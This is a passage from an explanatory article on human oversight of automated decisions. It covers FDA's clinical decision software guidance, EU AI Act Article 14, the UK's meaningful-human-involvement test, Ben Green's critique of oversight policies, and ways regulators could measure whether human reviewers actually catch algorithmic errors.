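When only one option is clinically appropriate, FDA now intends not to enforce the device requirements for software that recommends just that option, provided the software meets the other criteria. For example, the software might recommend a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The previous guidance, from 2022, seemed to require a list of options in every case, according to the law firm Covington. FDA has not changed its reading of the law, however, so the antibiotic software is still a device in principle. FDA also has not defined "clinically appropriate", so developers have to guess when one recommendation is enough.

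The fourth criterion requires that professionals have both the time and the information to check the basis for a recommendation. A professional who must act at once is unlikely to be able to do this, so software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the criterion. FDA adds that automation bias increases in urgent situations. The 2022 guidance had placed the limit on time-critical software under the third criterion. Moving it made little practical difference, according to Covington, and FDA still has not specified when a decision is time-critical.

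The FDA illustrates the limit with software that predicts cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks, from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test called BNP. The table shows how the criteria apply to two versions of the software.

| Criterion | Predicts future risk in general | Predicts risk in the next 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No images, signals or patterns | Met, because the inputs are individual findings and results | Met |
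| Uses medical information | Met | Met |
| Supports without directing | Gives only one prediction, but FDA can exercise discretion | Gives only one prediction, and discretion is unavailable because the next criterion fails |
| Allows independent review | Met if the software explains its inputs, method and testing | Not met, because the decision is urgent |
| Result | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates it as a device |

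Suppose both versions display "18%". A doctor who sees this as a long-term risk can repeat the blood pressure reading, look up the studies behind the model and discuss treatment at the next appointment. If the 18% refers to the next 24 hours, the doctor has to decide whether to send the patient to hospital now. The inputs and the number are the same, but the doctor has far less opportunity to notice a mistake. A prediction for the next week would fall between the two, and the guidance gives no cut-off.

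The fourth criterion requires that professionals be able to review a recommendation, not that they actually do so. FDA recommends that developers meet it by disclosing the inputs, the data behind the algorithm, the results of clinical validation and any missing information about the patient. In one of its examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the criterion because doctors cannot see which variables influenced the suggestions. But in experiments, people have accepted wrong answers even when they could check the evidence, and FDA says only that developers "may need" to test usability in some cases.

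The CJEU considered what lenders did with a score, while FDA considers what the software's maker intends. A ranked list of treatments could therefore satisfy FDA even if doctors always chose the top one. But FDA's approach lets a company know its legal position before it sells the software, which is not always possible under the SCHUFA ruling.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also starts from a system's intended purpose. It classifies software as high-risk if it is meant to assess creditworthiness or rank job applicants, whether or not anyone follows its output. A system in one of the listed areas can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, so a credit-scoring system remains high-risk even if the bank treats its score as one factor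 among many.

Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output
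- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure

A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

Article 14's wording on automation bias singles out systems that provide "information or recommendations" for human decisions, so a provider that leaves out the recommendation still has the duty. But the article mainly concerns what people are able to do, so a provider might try to comply with a warning about automation bias and a clearly labelled override button. Warnings have had mixed results in experiments, and an override button improves decisions only if people use it in the right cases. How much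 more Article 14 requires will depend on how regulators and courts interpret the word "effectively".

The rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14, do not yet apply to credit or hiring software. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a separate package, the AI Omnibus, postponed them. That amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date for these uses is 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, the date is 2 August 2028. The Act's original list of such products included medical devices.

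### The UK test of meaningful human involvement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can make regulations specifying what does or does not count as meaningful involvement. The new rules took effect in February 2026.

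The Act defines automation more carefully than the GDPR but permits more of it. Organisations no longer need one of the three exceptions to make most significant automated decisions. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records or ethnic origin. For any significant automated decision, the organisation must tell the person about it, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

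A bank employee who signs every refusal that a score suggests would probably not be meaningfully involved in the decision. An employee who reads the file, can approve the loan and sometimes does so probably would be. An employee who has the authority to disagree but only a minute for each file falls between the two. To classify that employee, a court would have to consider time as well as information and authority, the factors in the Uber case.

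It is less clear how the UK test would treat a credit agency. CJEU rulings from 2021 onwards do not bind UK courts, although judges may take them into account. If a UK court looked only at the lender, meaningful human review by the lender could take the whole process outside the rules on automated decisions. If it followed the SCHUFA ruling and treated the score as a separate decision, it would have to ask whether anyone was meaningfully involved in producing the score, and usually no one would be.

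### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, who ran the experiment with Chen on estimating defendants' risk, challenges the assumption behind these rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies and found three approaches. Some policies restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Others emphasise that officials may override an algorithm, like the override power in Article 14, and others require human involvement to be meaningful, as the UK test does.

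The argument runs as follows:

1. Policymakers allow governments to use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
2. The condition protects the public only if that person can recognise and correct the algorithm's mistakes.
3. Experiments suggest that people generally cannot do this reliably, and explanations and training have not solved the problem.
4. The policies therefore make flawed algorithms seem acceptable without making them safe.

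When a decision goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can also blame the official who failed to intervene, much as in Elish's moral crumple zones. Someone who would have opposed a fully automated system may accept the same system once it has an overseer, which is why Green thinks an ineffective safeguard can be worse than none.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any human oversight it plans would work. The public or its representatives would then have to review and approve that case before the agency could use the system.

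A reviewer can still be valuable without making decisions more accurate on average. The Uber drivers needed someone to listen to an explanation that the fraud software could not consider. Overrides have also helped in some settings, particularly where people had information that the algorithm lacked, as in the Colorado child welfare trial. And courts do not have to accept a company's claim that humans oversee its decisions. The Dutch judges asked what Uber's reviewers could see and change, and found the company's evidence insufficient.

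Green's proposal already allows for much of this, since an agency could keep a human reviewer if it had evidence that the reviewer helps. The remaining disagreement is about what should happen while nobody knows whether the reviewer helps. The Dutch drivers lost their accounts and then had to sue to find out whether anyone had reviewed the decision properly. Requiring evidence in advance would spare people that, but it would also delay systems that turn out to be better than the officials they assist. Public approval can become a formality too, and it is harder to apply to a private lender than to a government agency.

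### Evidence a regulator could demand

A regulator could start by testing overseers with known mistakes, much as airport security inserts images of fictional weapons into luggage scans. An agency could mix wrong recommendations into its officials' ordinary work, record whether they notice, and stop any wrong decision before it takes effect. If the officials catch 60 of 200 planted errors, their detection rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24% to 36%. The planted errors should resemble the system's real ones, since obvious mistakes would make the officials look better than they are.

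The regulator would also need to know how often reviewers reject correct recommendations. If a system is right in 90% of cases and reviewers correct 30% of its errors, oversight lowers accuracy once they override more than about 3% of the correct recommendations. The agency should report these rates separately for different groups, because reviewers could raise average accuracy while making decisions worse for a minority.

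To learn how the system affects reviewers' own judgement, which planted errors do not reveal, the agency could hide the output in a random sample of cases and compare the results, as the Dane County and Colorado trials did. This would also work for information-only tools, which have no recommendation to override. The comparison requires a reliable way to tell which decisions were right, and the selective labels problem makes that difficult in credit as well as bail.

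A regulator could judge whether a lender "draws strongly" on a score by comparing applicants just above and just below the lender's cut-off, who should otherwise be much alike. If the lender approves 80% of those just above it and 5% of those just below, the score largely determines the decision for these people, even if an employee signs every letter. If it approves 52% and 48%, the decisions must depend mostly on other information. A credit agency could ask its clients for these figures and use them to work out its own obligations. But a new client would have no such figures, and the agency has to inform the people it scores before that client makes its first decisions.
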